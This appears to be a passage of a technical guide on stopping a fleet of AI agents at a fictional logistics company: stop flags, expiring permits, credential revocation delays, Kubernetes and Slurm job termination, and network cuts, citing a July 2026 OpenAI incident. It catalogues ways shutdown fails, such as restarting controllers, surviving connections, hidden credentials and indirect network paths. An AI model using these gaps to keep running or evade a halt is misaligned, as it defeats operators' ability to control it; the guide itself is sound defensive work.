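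An agent interrupted partway through a step can repeat actions when it resumes. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum, CxyZyr asked how to stop an agent at any moment without losing its work. The reply advised against cancelling from outside, because LangGraph, LangChain's agent library, saves state only when a step is complete and resumes from the last completed step. If the interrupted step had already sent a payment, the agent could send it again. Giving each payment a unique reference and having the bank reject duplicates would prevent this.

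These commands can also return before the work has stopped. LangChain's cancel request normally returns once the server has accepted it, unless the caller asks it to wait until the run has stopped. OpenAI's library for developers who run the loop themselves has a cancel command that stops a run immediately by default, with an option to let the current turn finish first. The library may still be saving data after the last visible output. On the hosted service, deleting a session removes it from the interface, but OpenAI says physical cleanup may continue. An operator should cancel the work and confirm that it has stopped before deleting anything.

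### The stop flag

LangChain lets an operator cancel every pending and running run in a deployment with one request. This is close to what Ostrey needs, but it doesn't affect later runs, so the two o'clock batch would still start. OpenAI's hosted service also has scheduled automations that can start new work later. A lasting stop requires a flag that every new agent checks before doing anything else.

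Where the flag is stored determines what can erase it. If it is only in the scaffold's memory, a restart may set it back to "run". If it is a file in the agent's working folder, the agent's own tools can overwrite it. Ostrey would do better with a small separate service that agents can read but cannot change. One entry can stop all 300 agents, their sub-agents and the scheduled batch, and further entries can each stop one kind of work, such as payments. The service should not depend on Ostrey's single login, or an outage of that login would also make the flag unavailable.

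Many people should be able to set the flag but few should be able to clear it, because a mistaken stop would delay Ostrey's work, while a mistaken restart could resume the damage. For example, any engineer on duty might be able to set it, and clearing it might require two named managers. OpenAI's hosted service doesn't separate these permissions by itself. The same API key can send messages and cancel turns, and a message to an idle agent starts a new turn, so anyone who can stop the agent with that key can also restart it. If Ostrey revoked the key before cancelling the work, it would need another key to cancel it.

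Ostrey also has to decide what an agent does when it cannot read the flag. Many products keep running when they lose their connection to the user, because users usually want that. Sessions in Anthropic's agent view, a screen for managing several agents, keep running while the user is away. LangChain offers a setting that cancels a run if the program that started it disconnects.

It is dangerous for agents to carry on by default when they cannot check the stop flag. If a network fault separated Northfield from the flag service, the agents there would keep paying port fees and no order could reach them. But if agents stopped at the first failed check, a two-second fault would halt the whole fleet. A permit that expires is a reasonable compromise. Each successful check allows an agent to work for another five minutes, and the scaffold refuses to start a tool call once that time is up. A two-minute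 outage of the flag service then usually doesn't interrupt work. A longer one causes an unnecessary halt, but an agent that loses contact stops starting new actions within five minutes without anyone having to reach it. This is the software version of Nitzberg's keep-alive signal. Ostrey has 20 minutes to spare on a weekday, which easily covers the five-minute delay, but it has none to spare on a Sunday night until it shortens the decision stage.

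## Revoking keys, tokens and model access

The five-minute permit works only while the scaffold that enforces it works properly. Revoking access does not depend on the scaffold, because the service that the agent calls rejects its requests. Two kinds of service can do this: the one that supplies the model, and those that supply the agent's tools, data and machines.

### Cutting off the model or cutting off the tools

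If the model's provider refuses the agent's requests, the agent gets no new replies. Tool calls already under way still finish, and the scaffold still holds working credentials for mail, payments and cloud machines. Any ordinary program that the agent wrote and started also keeps running, since it doesn't need the model. A company that buys access to a model can delete its key or ask the provider to suspend its account. Ostrey is its own provider, so it can refuse the requests itself.

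If the operator instead revokes the agent's credentials for tools, the model still responds to the agent's requests. The agent can keep computing, change files on its own machine and use any other credentials it can access, but it can no longer use the revoked ones, for example to pay a port fee.

When an agent is doing damage through a tool, operators should revoke the tool's credential before cutting off the model. If the model has just generated five payment requests, the scaffold may still send all five after the model is cut off. Revoking the payment credential stops any that the scaffold has not yet sent.

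### How a service checks a credential

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string. On every request, the service looks up the key in its list, checks which account it belongs to and what that account may do, and accepts or refuses the request. Deleting the key from the list should therefore stop the agent at its next request.

Large services keep copies of the list in many places, however, so a deletion takes time to reach them all. The security company Aikido deleted Google API keys with access to Gemini, Google's AI model, and found that they kept working for 23 minutes. A newer type of Gemini key stopped working after about one minute. Google does not intend to fix the longer delay, according to CyberInsider's *Google won't fix API key staying active for 23 mins after deletion*.

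A signed token works more like a dated pass. The login system writes on it whom it identifies, which service it is for and when it expires, and then adds a digital signature. The service that receives the token typically does the following:

1. It reads which signing key the login system used and finds the matching public key, often in a saved copy.
2. It checks the signature, which shows that the login system issued the token and that nobody has altered it.
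3. It checks that the token comes from the right login system and is meant for this service.
4. It compares the expiry time with the clock.
5. It works out whether the agent's permissions cover the request.

The service can complete the first four steps without contacting the login system. That keeps the check fast, but a token still passes if someone deleted the account a minute ago. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, Azure DevOps may take up to an hour to react to a deleted account without extra measures, because it waits for the token to expire. Replacing the signing key would eventually invalidate every token, but services may not pick up the change for a day, since Microsoft suggests that they check for new keys every 24 hours.

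The fifth step often determines how quickly an operator can stop an agent. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, temporary credentials stay valid until they expire. However, *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS evaluates their permissions each time a program uses them, so a rule that denies every request can make the credentials useless before they expire.

Other services read the permissions from the token itself. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, offers "managed identities", which let a program log in without its developers handling any keys, so they are an obvious choice for an agent. But the token lists the identity's groups and roles, and Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* warns that Azure keeps a copy of it for around 24 hours. Nobody can force an early refresh, so removing an agent from a group may take hours to take effect. A tool that checks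 permissions only at startup is worse still. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that it can keep using an outdated "allow" decision.

### Published lifetimes and delays

The AWS figures below come from AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* and the AWS Security Blog. The Google figures come from Google Cloud's *Token types* and *Access change propagation*. Most of the figures for Entra, Microsoft's login system for organizations, come from Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide. A role is a set of permissions that a program takes on for one session, and a service account is an account for a program.

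| Provider | How long a token lasts | How long a permission change takes to spread |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Roles: 1 hour by default, up to 12 hours. Some other temporary credentials: up to 36 hours | "A few minutes" |
| Google Cloud | Service accounts: 5 minutes to 12 hours | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer. Group changes: potentially hours |
| Microsoft Entra | 60 to 90 minutes by default. With continuous access evaluation: 20 to 28 hours | Urgent events: up to 15 minutes. Group and access policy changes: up to a day |

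These delays are not guaranteed limits. IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023) reports a December 2023 incident in which permission changes at AWS took longer than usual to spread, while existing credentials kept working. An operator trying to revoke its agents' access during the incident could have waited longer than usual for the change to take effect, and the agents could have kept using their credentials in the meantime.

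Continuous access evaluation, in the last row, cancels tokens before they expire. When an administrator disables an account, Entra notifies the services that accept its tokens, and they refuse the account's tokens even if those have not expired. Microsoft lets these tokens last for up to 28 hours because it relies on the notifications to end access sooner. If a notification failed to arrive, the token would keep working at that service until it expired.

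This fast route is limited for agents. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers software that logs in as itself. For such software, the feature applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft's services. Developers have to opt in, and managed identities are excluded. An agent's access may therefore not end within minutes, even where an employee's does.

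Removing all the agents from a group is often the slowest way to stop them, although it looks convenient. Google Cloud notes that removing an account from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding one. Microsoft recommends giving permissions directly to a managed identity when changes have to take effect quickly.

### From 67 minutes to seven

Suppose Ostrey's tokens last 60 minutes, the default for AWS roles, and a permission change takes seven minutes to reach every server. The seven-minute figure is from Google Cloud's estimate, which includes the words "or longer", so a change could take more time.

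Ostrey's agents send payments through a payment server, which accepts any token from the login system until the token expires, 60 minutes after it was issued. At noon an administrator disables an agent's account. One login server does not receive the change until 12:07, and just before then it issues the agent a new token. The payment server accepts that token until 1:07, so the agent can keep sending payments for up to 7 + 60 = 67 minutes after its account is disabled.

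Session revocation makes the payment server reject tokens that are already in use. If it covers every token for the account and takes seven minutes to spread, exposure falls to seven minutes.

Some revocations cover only tokens issued before a cutoff. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a cutoff about 30 seconds after the command, to allow time for the command to spread. If spreading takes seven minutes, an agent could get a token at 12:05 that a revocation sent at 12:00 would not cover. Ostrey would have to revoke again at 12:07, when no login server can issue new tokens, and wait until 12:14 for the second command to spread.

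| What Ostrey does at noon | Last possible payment | Most the agents could pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Disables the account | 1:07 | $670,000 |
| Disables the account and revokes all its tokens | 12:07 | $70,000 |
| Disables the account, revokes with a cutoff, and revokes again at 12:07 | 12:14 | $140,000 |

Disabling the account alone would allow a loss of more than $600,000, the amount Ostrey regards as serious. It would also break the 60-minute requirement if Ostrey relied only on this layer. On a weekday, the company needs 27 minutes to detect the problem, decide and pass on the order, and ten more to confirm the result. Disabling the account alone adds 67 minutes, for a total of 104. If this layer took seven minutes instead, the total would be 44.

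Revoking existing sessions without blocking new ones would not work either. At AWS, an agent that still has the right to take on the role opens a new session after the cutoff, so the administrator also has to withdraw that right. Writing these rules in advance helps. AWS's *Revoke user access* assumes that a rule denying everything already exists, and AWS recommends automating the procedure.

A success message shows only that the login system accepted the change. Microsoft (2026) warns that Entra may still show an account's old state if it is read immediately after the change, especially by a program. To confirm that access has ended, Ostrey can keep a test agent with the same kind of token, revoke that token along with the others, and have the agent repeat a harmless request at both sites until the payment server refuses it.

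### Credentials that the operator doesn't know about

Ostrey's login system lists the tokens it has issued, but not the supplier password in a settings file or the key that a developer pasted into an agent's instructions last spring. This problem arose during the July 2026 incident, when a credential clean-up failed.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents and their keys, regularly comparing it with the agents that are actually running, and refusing any key that is not in it. The refusal is the most useful part, because otherwise a forgotten key keeps working through a halt. If unregistered keys are refused, the forgotten key fails on an ordinary day and somebody complains, so staff learn about it before they need to halt anything. Ostrey can enforce this rule only on its own services, so it still has to change the supplier's password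 by hand.

Revoking a key stops every copy an agent has made of it, but credentials the agent obtained with the key are harder to stop. Google Cloud's *Method* reference for deleting service account keys states that deletion does not revoke short-lived credentials already issued from the key. Aikido found that a deleted service account key stopped working in about five seconds. A token obtained with the key may still work for hours, and Google Cloud lists such tokens as not revocable, so the key's quick failure could easily mislead an administrator. Ostrey would also have to remove the account's permissions.

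AWS has a partial solution for sessions that an agent opens from other sessions. An operator can attach a "source identity" to the first session. Nobody can change this identity once it is set, and it carries over into later sessions, so a single rule denying it applies to all of them. But the source identity has to be in place from the start, and AWS's cutoff by issue time does not affect long-term keys, including any the agent has created. It is easier to prevent agents from creating credentials at all. Where agents need to delegate, the agencies want every grant to have an expiry time and a record.

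### Switching to another model provider

When the model's provider refuses requests, the agent stops working only if its scaffold has no other model to call. Companies often configure a second provider so that an outage at the first does not interrupt their work. If the scaffold treats every refused request as an outage, it will automatically switch to the second provider when the first suspends the account, without any decision by the model.

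Ostrey could send all model requests through one gateway, a server that alone holds the keys for every provider. The agents would hold only a credential for the gateway, so Ostrey could cut them all off there. If an account is suspended, the gateway should set the stop flag, but after a timeout it can switch to the second provider. The gateway won't stop an agent that can reach a model another way, such as by renting a machine and loading a published model on it. Ostrey would therefore have to revoke the agent's cloud and purchasing credentials when it cuts off gateway access.

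### Actions already in the queue

A service usually checks a credential when it accepts a request, which may be long before it carries the request out. Suppose an agent schedules a port fee payment at 11:55 a.m. to go out at 6 p.m., and Ostrey revokes all the agent's credentials at noon. The payment still goes out at 6 p.m. because the payment server sends it to the bank under its own login.

Ostrey needs a separate command to freeze the queue and a record of which agent ordered each payment. The payment server could also recheck the agent's permissions just before paying. That would block the port fee, but it would also block legitimate payments from agents that Ostrey has since retired. Scheduled jobs and cloud machines an agent has set up raise the same problem, because they often run under their own identities.

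### Credentials that lapse unless renewed

Revoking access on command works only if someone gives the command and a working system delivers it; otherwise, access continues. A short-lived credential expires without a command, like the five-minute permit, but the service enforces its time limit, whereas the scaffold enforces the permit's. The agencies recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

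The drawback of short-lived tokens is that ordinary work depends on the renewal service. Suppose agents renew their tokens halfway through the lifetime. With 60-minute tokens, an agent can keep access for up to an hour after Ostrey stops renewing, but every agent can work through an outage of up to 30 minutes. With ten-minute tokens, an agent can keep access for at most ten minutes, and every agent can work through an outage of up to five. Google Cloud lists an outage of its identity service on June 12, 2025, that lasted 2 hours 54 minutes. An outage that long could halt the whole fleet with either token lifetime if it prevented renewals.

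Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk. The UK's Ministry of Justice uses a one-hour lifetime and refuses requests for longer ones because it could not end a stolen eight-hour session early, according to its *Token Lifetime Policy*. Cloud providers also set minimum token lifetimes of five minutes for Google Cloud service accounts and 15 minutes for AWS temporary credentials.

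If Ostrey's renewal service renews any token on request, an agent can keep its access indefinitely. The service should therefore read the stop flag at each renewal and refuse if the flag is set to "stop". The agent also must not hold a permanent key that it can exchange for new tokens elsewhere.

Ostrey should use both revocation, for speed, and expiry, in case the revocation command fails. If the login system goes down, its administrators can't revoke anything, but the agents' tokens still expire. Expiry doesn't help if an attacker takes control of the login system, because the attacker can keep issuing new tokens.

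## Terminating jobs on the cluster

Revoking an agent's keys doesn't stop its scaffold or the model from running. To stop them, Ostrey has to terminate their jobs, which it does through the program that started the jobs.

### What a scheduler does

A cluster scheduler keeps a list of the work that should be running. It compares what each job needs, such as chips and memory, with what each machine has free, and starts the job where it fits.

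Kubernetes is commonly used for services that must run continuously, such as Ostrey's model copies. It runs work in Pods, each made up of one or more containers on the same machine. Slurm is common on clusters that train models, and it mostly runs batch jobs, which end on their own. Both have a control plane that keeps the list of jobs and a small program on every machine (the kubelet in Kubernetes) that carries out instructions. A stop command first changes the list, and the job ends only when the program on the machine acts on the change.

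### From the command to the dead process

Suppose an engineer deletes one Pod. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the default sequence in version 1.36, from 2026, is as follows:

1. The control plane marks the Pod for deletion, and the Pod appears in the list as "Terminating".
2. The kubelet on the Pod's machine sees the mark and runs the Pod's clean-up command, if it has one.
3. The main process in each container receives TERM, the mild signal that asks it to finish.
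4. After a grace period of 30 seconds, any process still running receives KILL, the stronger signal.
5. The control plane removes the Pod from the list.

The grace period can last longer than 30 seconds. If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the full period starts again. The team that runs a service can also set a longer period, perhaps ten minutes so that customers' requests can finish, and may have forgotten the setting by the time of an emergency. An engineer can override the setting in the delete command.

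To stop a Pod quickly, an engineer should set its grace period to one second rather than zero. A grace period of zero, combined with the option to force deletion, makes the control plane remove the Pod from the list without waiting for the machine to confirm that it has stopped. The kubelet normally kills the processes soon afterwards, but Kubernetes' documentation warns that the work "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely", and the engineer would no longer see it in the list.

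Slurm's cancel command works similarly. It wakes any suspended process, sends TERM, waits and then sends KILL. The default wait is also 30 seconds, according to *slurm.conf*, the settings reference from Slurm's developer, SchedMD. The command can also send KILL straight away, but according to Slurm's manual, sending KILL to a whole job ends only the steps under way and does not cancel the job, so its next step could still start.

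A process that is waiting for a disk or a network file system can survive even KILL, because Linux may not act on signals until the wait is over. In *Job not ending with signals*, a SchedMD support case from 2022, Slurm sent KILL to a job and gave up 60 seconds later. The default limit is still 60 seconds, or five times the cluster's message timeout if that is longer. Slurm then stops sending new jobs to the machine. A reply to Xaver in *cgroup/v2*, a discussion among Slurm users from August 2026, describes the same sequence with a hung network file system.

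SchedMD's *Slurm Troubleshooting Guide* recommends repairing the file system or rebooting the machine. An administrator can also put the machine back into service, but the guide warns that this leaves the process in place. Such a process poses little danger, since it does nothing while it waits and the pending KILL should end it as soon as the wait is over. But Ostrey cannot confirm a halt until the process is gone.

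With default settings, a Pod should be gone in about 30 seconds, and Slurm takes about 90 seconds to detect a process it cannot kill. Both fit into the three minutes that Ostrey allows for execution, but a reboot might not.

### Why stopped work comes back

Schedulers automatically replace jobs that disappear, so that a service can survive a machine failure without anyone intervening. They also replace jobs that someone kills deliberately, unless the instruction to run those jobs has changed too. In Kubernetes, this instruction is often a Deployment, a record that specifies, for example, that 40 copies of a Pod should exist. Software called a controller enforces the record.

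| What the engineer ends | What starts it again | What she has to change |
|---|---|---|
| A process in a container | The kubelet, after 10 seconds at first and up to 5 minutes after repeated failures | The Pod |
| A Pod | The Deployment's controller, almost at once | The number of copies in the Deployment |
| A Deployment | A tool that copies stored configuration to the cluster | The stored configuration |
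| A machine running a Slurm job | Slurm, on another machine | The job, by cancelling it first |

Setting a Deployment's number of copies to zero is better than deleting its Pods, because the controller then deletes the Pods itself and does not replace them. Even this change may be overwritten. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, runs Slurm on top of Kubernetes and warns customers that Argo, a tool of the kind in the table's third row, overwrites manual changes to the cluster. Argo could set Ostrey's number of copies back to 40 while everyone believed the agents had stopped.

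Kubernetes can restart a Pod's containers even if the Pod is set never to restart. Version 1.36 offers a rule that overrides this setting and restarts all of a Pod's containers on the same machine, which is useful for AI training because finding new machines is slow. Kubernetes may also run a container again after losing track of the container's state, for instance when the kubelet restarts.

Training runs are especially easy to restart because the program usually looks for its latest checkpoint and continues from there. A run killed seven minutes after its last save loses only those seven minutes of work. Slurm requeues batch jobs by default after a machine fails. If Ostrey tried to stop a fine-tuning run by switching off its machines, Slurm would mark them as down after 300 seconds without a response and requeue the job, which would have to wait another 120 seconds. The run could be training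 again on other machines about seven minutes after the switch-off. By default, Slurm can requeue a job five times before holding it for an administrator.

Killing one process of a large run is not enough, because Slurm leaves the others running by default. The engineer should cancel the job itself and then look for anything that resubmits it, such as a nightly schedule. This works only if the agents cannot write to the control plane, because an agent with administrator access could restore the instruction to run the job.

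### When the scheduler cannot reach a machine

The kubelet sends the control plane a regular signal that its machine is working. If the network between them fails, the signal stops, but the machine and its Pods keep running. Under the default settings described in AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, the control plane marks the machine as unhealthy after 40 seconds without a signal, and after another five minutes it marks the machine's Pods for deletion and starts replacements elsewhere. The old Pods appear as "Terminating", but they keep running until the machine reconnects and the kubelet receives the instruction to stop them.

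A network fault can double the number of running agents. An Ostrey agent on the isolated machine may still be able to reach the bank, and its replacement starts work 5 minutes and 40 seconds after the fault. *Debugging Forever Terminating Pods in Kubernetes* (2025), a post on an engineer's blog, describes a real case in which one machine dropped out of a cluster. Its Pod stayed on "Terminating" after the controller had started another on a healthy machine. The cause could have been the network, the hardware or the software that ran the virtual machine, and the Pod's status did not show which. Kubernetes' documentation on shutdowns explains that Pods can also stay on "Terminating" when their machine is switched off, so an engineer who sees that status cannot tell whether the agent has stopped or is still paying port fees.

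Kubernetes does not always remove Pods from machines it cannot reach. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, if no machine in a cluster responds, the control plane treats this as a problem with its own connection and evicts nothing. AWS's version also evicts nothing when at least 55 percent of the machines in a zone are unreachable, except in very small clusters. This is sensible for keeping a service running, but a widespread network failure therefore triggers no automatic stop. An engineer can still order a deletion, but it waits in the control plane until the machines reconnect.

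Shutting down the control plane or stopping the kubelet does not stop the agents either. Their pods keep running, and the operator loses the easiest way to end them.

Rebooting a machine that is cut off from the control plane does stop its agents. AWS explains that when the kubelet starts, it requests the list of Pods to run from the control plane. If it gets no response, it starts only "static" Pods, which are defined on the machine itself. The agents therefore stay stopped until the connection returns, and remain stopped afterward if someone has set their number to zero in the meantime. The machine can be restarted by someone at the data center or by an administrator using the server's separate management controller.

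Slurm declares a machine down if it does not respond for five minutes and can then requeue its jobs, although a machine that has lost only its network connection may still be running them. Slurm can also keep listing jobs after their machine has been removed. Pathak (2024), in *Jobs of a user are stuck in Completing stage*, reported jobs that nobody could cancel because the machine that had managed them was no longer in the cluster. Another user advised rebooting the machine, which is difficult once it has been removed.

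### Finding the right jobs

An engineer can end only the jobs she can find. In Kubernetes, teams can label Pods, for example with "agent type: port fees", and delete every Pod with a given label in one command. Deployments have separate labels. If a team labels the Pods but not the Deployment that manages them, an engineer searching by label will find the agents but miss the Deployment, which will replace the Pods she deletes.

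Slurm's cancel command can select jobs by account, user, job name, group of machines, priority class, state or workload key (a label the operator defines). Recurring jobs have a separate option. No filter is specifically for AI models, so the operator has to record the model in the job name or workload key. Combining filters selects only the jobs that match all of them, so adding a filter "to be safe" can leave jobs running.

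Ostrey would need at least four labels: model, checkpoint, agent type and task. It could use the model label to find every version of a model, and the checkpoint label to find only one version, such as the one from last week's fine-tuning. The agent type would distinguish agents that make payments from agents that chase suppliers, and the task label would identify everything working on one shipment. The checkpoint label should identify the exact file, since a name like "latest" refers to a different file every few days.

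Nobody can add these labels reliably during an emergency, when staff are still trying to find out which job is running what. The software that launches jobs should add them and refuse any job without them. Slurm can already refuse jobs that have no valid workload key. Processes started outside the scheduler have no label and do not appear in its job list.

OpenAI was still developing its company-wide shutdown tools in late August 2026, when it published its technical report on the July incident. The affected family of research models was reported shut down by July 23, but six days later OpenAI found another checkpoint of the same family still in use, with little traffic. If every job had carried a checkpoint label, a search for one label across all clusters would probably have found that checkpoint on the first day.

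### One order, 300 agents

Suppose Ostrey's stop flag has failed, so the engineers turn to the scheduler. Each agent runs in its own Pod, with 180 in a Kubernetes cluster at Northfield and 120 in another at Quayside. A network fault has cut the Quayside machines off from their control plane at a third site, but the agents there can still reach the model and the bank.

At noon the engineers search for Deployments with the "agent" label and set their number of copies to zero. They then delete every agent Pod they can find. Their search has missed one Deployment at Northfield because the team that created it labelled only the Pods. That Deployment keeps 40 port fee agents running by replacing the deleted Pods.

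| Moment | Northfield | Quayside | Agents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| During the first 30 seconds | Up to 180 old, 40 new | 120 | Up to 340 |
| One minute after the order | 40 new | 120 | 160 |
| After Quayside reconnects | 40 new | 0 | 40 |
| After the engineers set the last Deployment to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order can briefly increase the number of running agents, because Kubernetes stops counting a Pod once it starts terminating. If there is room, the controller can start 40 replacements while the old agents are still running during their grace period.

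A minute after the order, the list shows 40 Pods running and 120 terminating. An engineer who takes "Terminating" to mean "nearly gone" would report that 40 agents are left, when all 160 are still running. If she forced the deletion to tidy up the list, the 120 would disappear from it but keep running at Quayside.

Stopping almost half the agents may not have reduced the possible loss. The bank's limit of $10,000 a minute applies to all the agents together, and the 40 that came back are the ones that pay port fees. If those 40 can send enough payments to reach the limit, Ostrey could still lose money as fast as before.

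To finish the shutdown, the engineers set the forgotten Deployment to zero replicas and ask Quayside to reboot the machines that run the agents. If they had deleted the Quayside Pods without changing the Deployments, 120 new agents would have started as soon as the link came back.

### Selected jobs, whole clusters or one set of weights

Ostrey could also have aimed more widely. The times here are rough estimates for a company of its size:

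| What Ostrey stops | Time | What it can miss | What else it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected jobs | About a minute | Jobs without labels, forgotten restart rules | Almost nothing |
| Both clusters | Several minutes | Isolated machines, jobs outside the scheduler | Customer chat, warehouse search |
| All use of one set of weights | Minutes for known jobs, days for a full search | Unknown copies of the file | Everything that uses the model |

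Stopping a whole cluster doesn't require labels, which is its main advantage when the engineers don't trust their list. They should first mark every machine as unschedulable, so that replacement Pods can't start, and then delete the Pods, because the mark doesn't stop Pods that are already running. Kubernetes exempts Pods that belong on every machine, such as those that collect logs, from the mark, so an agent in one of those would start again after being deleted.

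When the model itself is the danger, whichever agent calls it, engineers should stop all use of its weights. They end every job that has the model loaded and block access to the weights file. Blocking access doesn't affect copies already in memory, because a running model doesn't need to read its file again. But if a forgotten rule restarts a job, the new job can't load the weights and so can't answer requests. Machines often keep local copies of the file to start faster, and the engineers have to delete or lock those too. OpenAI moved the checkpoints of its research model to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

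For runaway payments, Ostrey should stop the selected jobs first and decide in advance how long to wait before stopping everything. If the count has not reached zero after three minutes, the engineers stop both clusters, and customers lose the chat for an afternoon. Without such a rule, the engineers would probably keep looking for the forgotten Deployment while payments continued at up to $10,000 a minute.

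## Cutting the network

In the last example, a network fault cut the Quayside agents off from their scheduler but not from the bank, so they kept paying port fees and could not receive commands. A deliberate cut should separate the agents from everything they could damage while leaving the operator in control of them.

A network cut stops communication and any action that depends on a machine across the cut, such as making a payment or sending an email, but local computing continues. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a conceptual framework for much larger emergencies, therefore treats containment as only the first of two steps. Lifting containment before someone has dealt with the threat brings back the original danger, so Ostrey would have to end the agents before restoring the connection.

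Ostrey has two links worth cutting. Cutting the one between the agents and the outside world protects the bank account. If the link between the scaffolds and the model is cut, the agents can't decide on anything new, but like revoking access to the model, this isn't enough on its own. After both cuts, only ordinary software remains, working on the files it can reach.

### From a sandbox rule to an unplugged cable

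The cuts below run from narrow to wide. The 30 seconds comes from a Microsoft employee, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Cut | Speed | Who can reverse it | Existing connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox rule | Usually seconds, without confirmation | Anyone who can change the cluster's network rules | Depends on the network software |
| Cloud firewall rule | About 30 seconds | Anyone who can change the cloud account's network settings | Often continue |
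| Cluster gateway | Seconds to a minute | The network team | End if the gateway shuts down, but may survive a rule change |
| Internet routes | Minutes | Whoever runs the border routers | Stall, because replies cannot get back |
| Unplugged fiber | Minutes with staff on site, otherwise hours | Someone standing at the cable | Stop, but may resume after a short break |

A sandbox is a closed-off environment for an agent's programs. In Kubernetes, an engineer can restrict a sandbox with a network policy, which applies to every Pod with a given label. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes several ways in which a policy can fail without any warning. Kubernetes accepts a policy even if the cluster has no network software that can enforce it, and the policy then has no effect. Policies are also additive, so if one allows the port fee agents to reach the bank, adding a "deny all" policy in an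 emergency does not block that traffic. The engineer has to change or delete the first policy. Policies usually don't apply to Pods that use their machine's own network address. Kubernetes cannot show exactly when a policy takes effect, so Ostrey would have to test the connection itself.

A cluster gateway passes traffic between a cluster and everything outside it. Shutting it down also cuts off agents that nobody has labelled, because they use the same exit. Traffic inside the cluster continues, so the agents can still reach one another and any model copy there. The cut is complete only if the gateway is the only way out, and a private link to another company or a second site can easily be missing from the network diagram.

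The next wider cut makes a whole site's addresses unreachable. Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver to. If a network withdraws an announcement, other networks lose their route to those addresses. Two-way connections fail because replies can't return, but packets may still leave, so a message that needs no reply could get out. Ostrey probably couldn't make this cut itself, because its addresses at Northfield may well belong to the data center company, which could be using the same announcement for other tenants.

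Unplugging the fiber stops traffic in both directions, and nobody can reverse it through software. But a data center usually has several cables entering by different routes, and someone has to know about all of them. The programs at each end may also keep trying to reconnect for several minutes, so a connection can resume if someone plugs the cable back in quickly.

### Connections that survive a new rule

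The cloud firewall is the most convenient of these cuts and the most likely to mislead an operator. Before two programs exchange data, they usually open a connection, which may then carry thousands of packets. Many cloud firewalls check their rules when the connection opens and record it, a practice called tracking, so that replies can pass without a separate rule.

A firewall's record of open connections can keep a connection alive after an engineer removes the rule that allowed it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* explains that a security group, AWS's firewall, keeps letting packets through on tracked connections until they time out. By default, this happens after 350 seconds of idle time on most of AWS's newest generation of machines and after 432,000 seconds (five days) on the others. A connection in regular use is never idle for that long, and AWS recommends that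 programs with long-lived connections send a small message at least every five minutes to keep them open.

Suppose an Ostrey agent opens a connection to the payment server at 11:50, and at noon an engineer deletes the firewall rule that allows it. She tries to connect from a test machine, fails, and reports that the agents can no longer pay. But the agent is still sending payments over its old connection. At the bank's limit of $10,000 a minute, the loss could reach $600,000 by one o'clock. To catch this, she would have to test a connection opened before the change.

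Whether AWS tracks a connection depends partly on how strict the firewall rules are. If they allow all traffic of that kind in both directions, the firewall generally doesn't track the connection, and removing the rule ends it immediately. AWS does track connections allowed by a narrower rule, such as one for a single address. It always tracks connections that pass through certain equipment, including its load balancers and the gateways that private machines use to reach the internet. Removing a rule may therefore end connections immediately in a loosely configured test environment but not in a stricter production environment.

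AWS's remedy is a network access control list, a second kind of firewall that covers a whole subnet (a block of addresses). It doesn't track connections, so a blocking entry also breaks existing ones. The entry blocks the same traffic for everything else in the subnet, so Ostrey should give its agents their own subnet. It should also write the blocking entry in advance.

Other providers' firewalls behave similarly. Changes to Azure's network security groups affect only new connections. In the Microsoft forum thread *NSG Rule time to be effective*, an employee advises allowing 30 seconds for a change to spread and confirms that active traffic continues. Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect* says that after a change to inbound rules, the system clears its records and existing connections have to pass the new rules, but a change to outbound rules doesn't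 affect existing connections. An agent calling a bank makes an outbound connection, so the connection would continue after a change to the outbound rules.

These rules don't cover all traffic. Programs use the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate the names of other machines into numerical addresses. AWS's security groups don't affect lookups through AWS's own DNS service, and Azure exempts DNS and a few other built-in services by default. A lookup carries very little data, but it is still communication with the outside, and both companies offer a separate way to restrict it.

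### Indirect paths through shared services

A machine without internet access can still affect the internet if it can get another machine to act for it. Companies run many legitimate services that act for other machines. A mail server sends messages, a document tool loads pictures from web pages, and a backup service copies files to another site. Each needs a connection that the agents may not have.

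This weakness mattered in July 2026. OpenAI reports that the workloads involved had no direct internet access, but that this was not enough when they could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private links that led further.

Ostrey can look for such paths by listing every service its agents can reach, then every service those can reach, and so on until the list stops growing. Suppose the agents at Northfield can reach a document store, which copies its files to Quayside, where another service publishes some of them on a website for customers. Blocking the agents' own outside traffic at Northfield would leave that path open, although no single connection on it looks dangerous. Ostrey should also include services that aren't supposed to pass on requests, since a flaw could let one of them do so.

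Once Ostrey finds a path, it can cut the agents off from the shared service, remove the service's outside access, or limit the service to a short list of destinations. Limiting the destinations is often the only practical choice for a service that other departments need. Mascellino reports that the NCSC advises denying connections by default where possible and allowing only the necessary ones, either by listing them or through a proxy that can interpret the service's traffic. Engineers then have only a short list of connections to close in an emergency.

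### Two layers of isolation at OpenAI

After the incident, OpenAI began building two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk and untrusted model code, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. The code has to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits its access to the real one. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that this code can reach, so that they don't offer an easier way around the isolation. High-risk workloads are not allowed direct or indirect internet access, except that some can use a cached service that specific workflows need.

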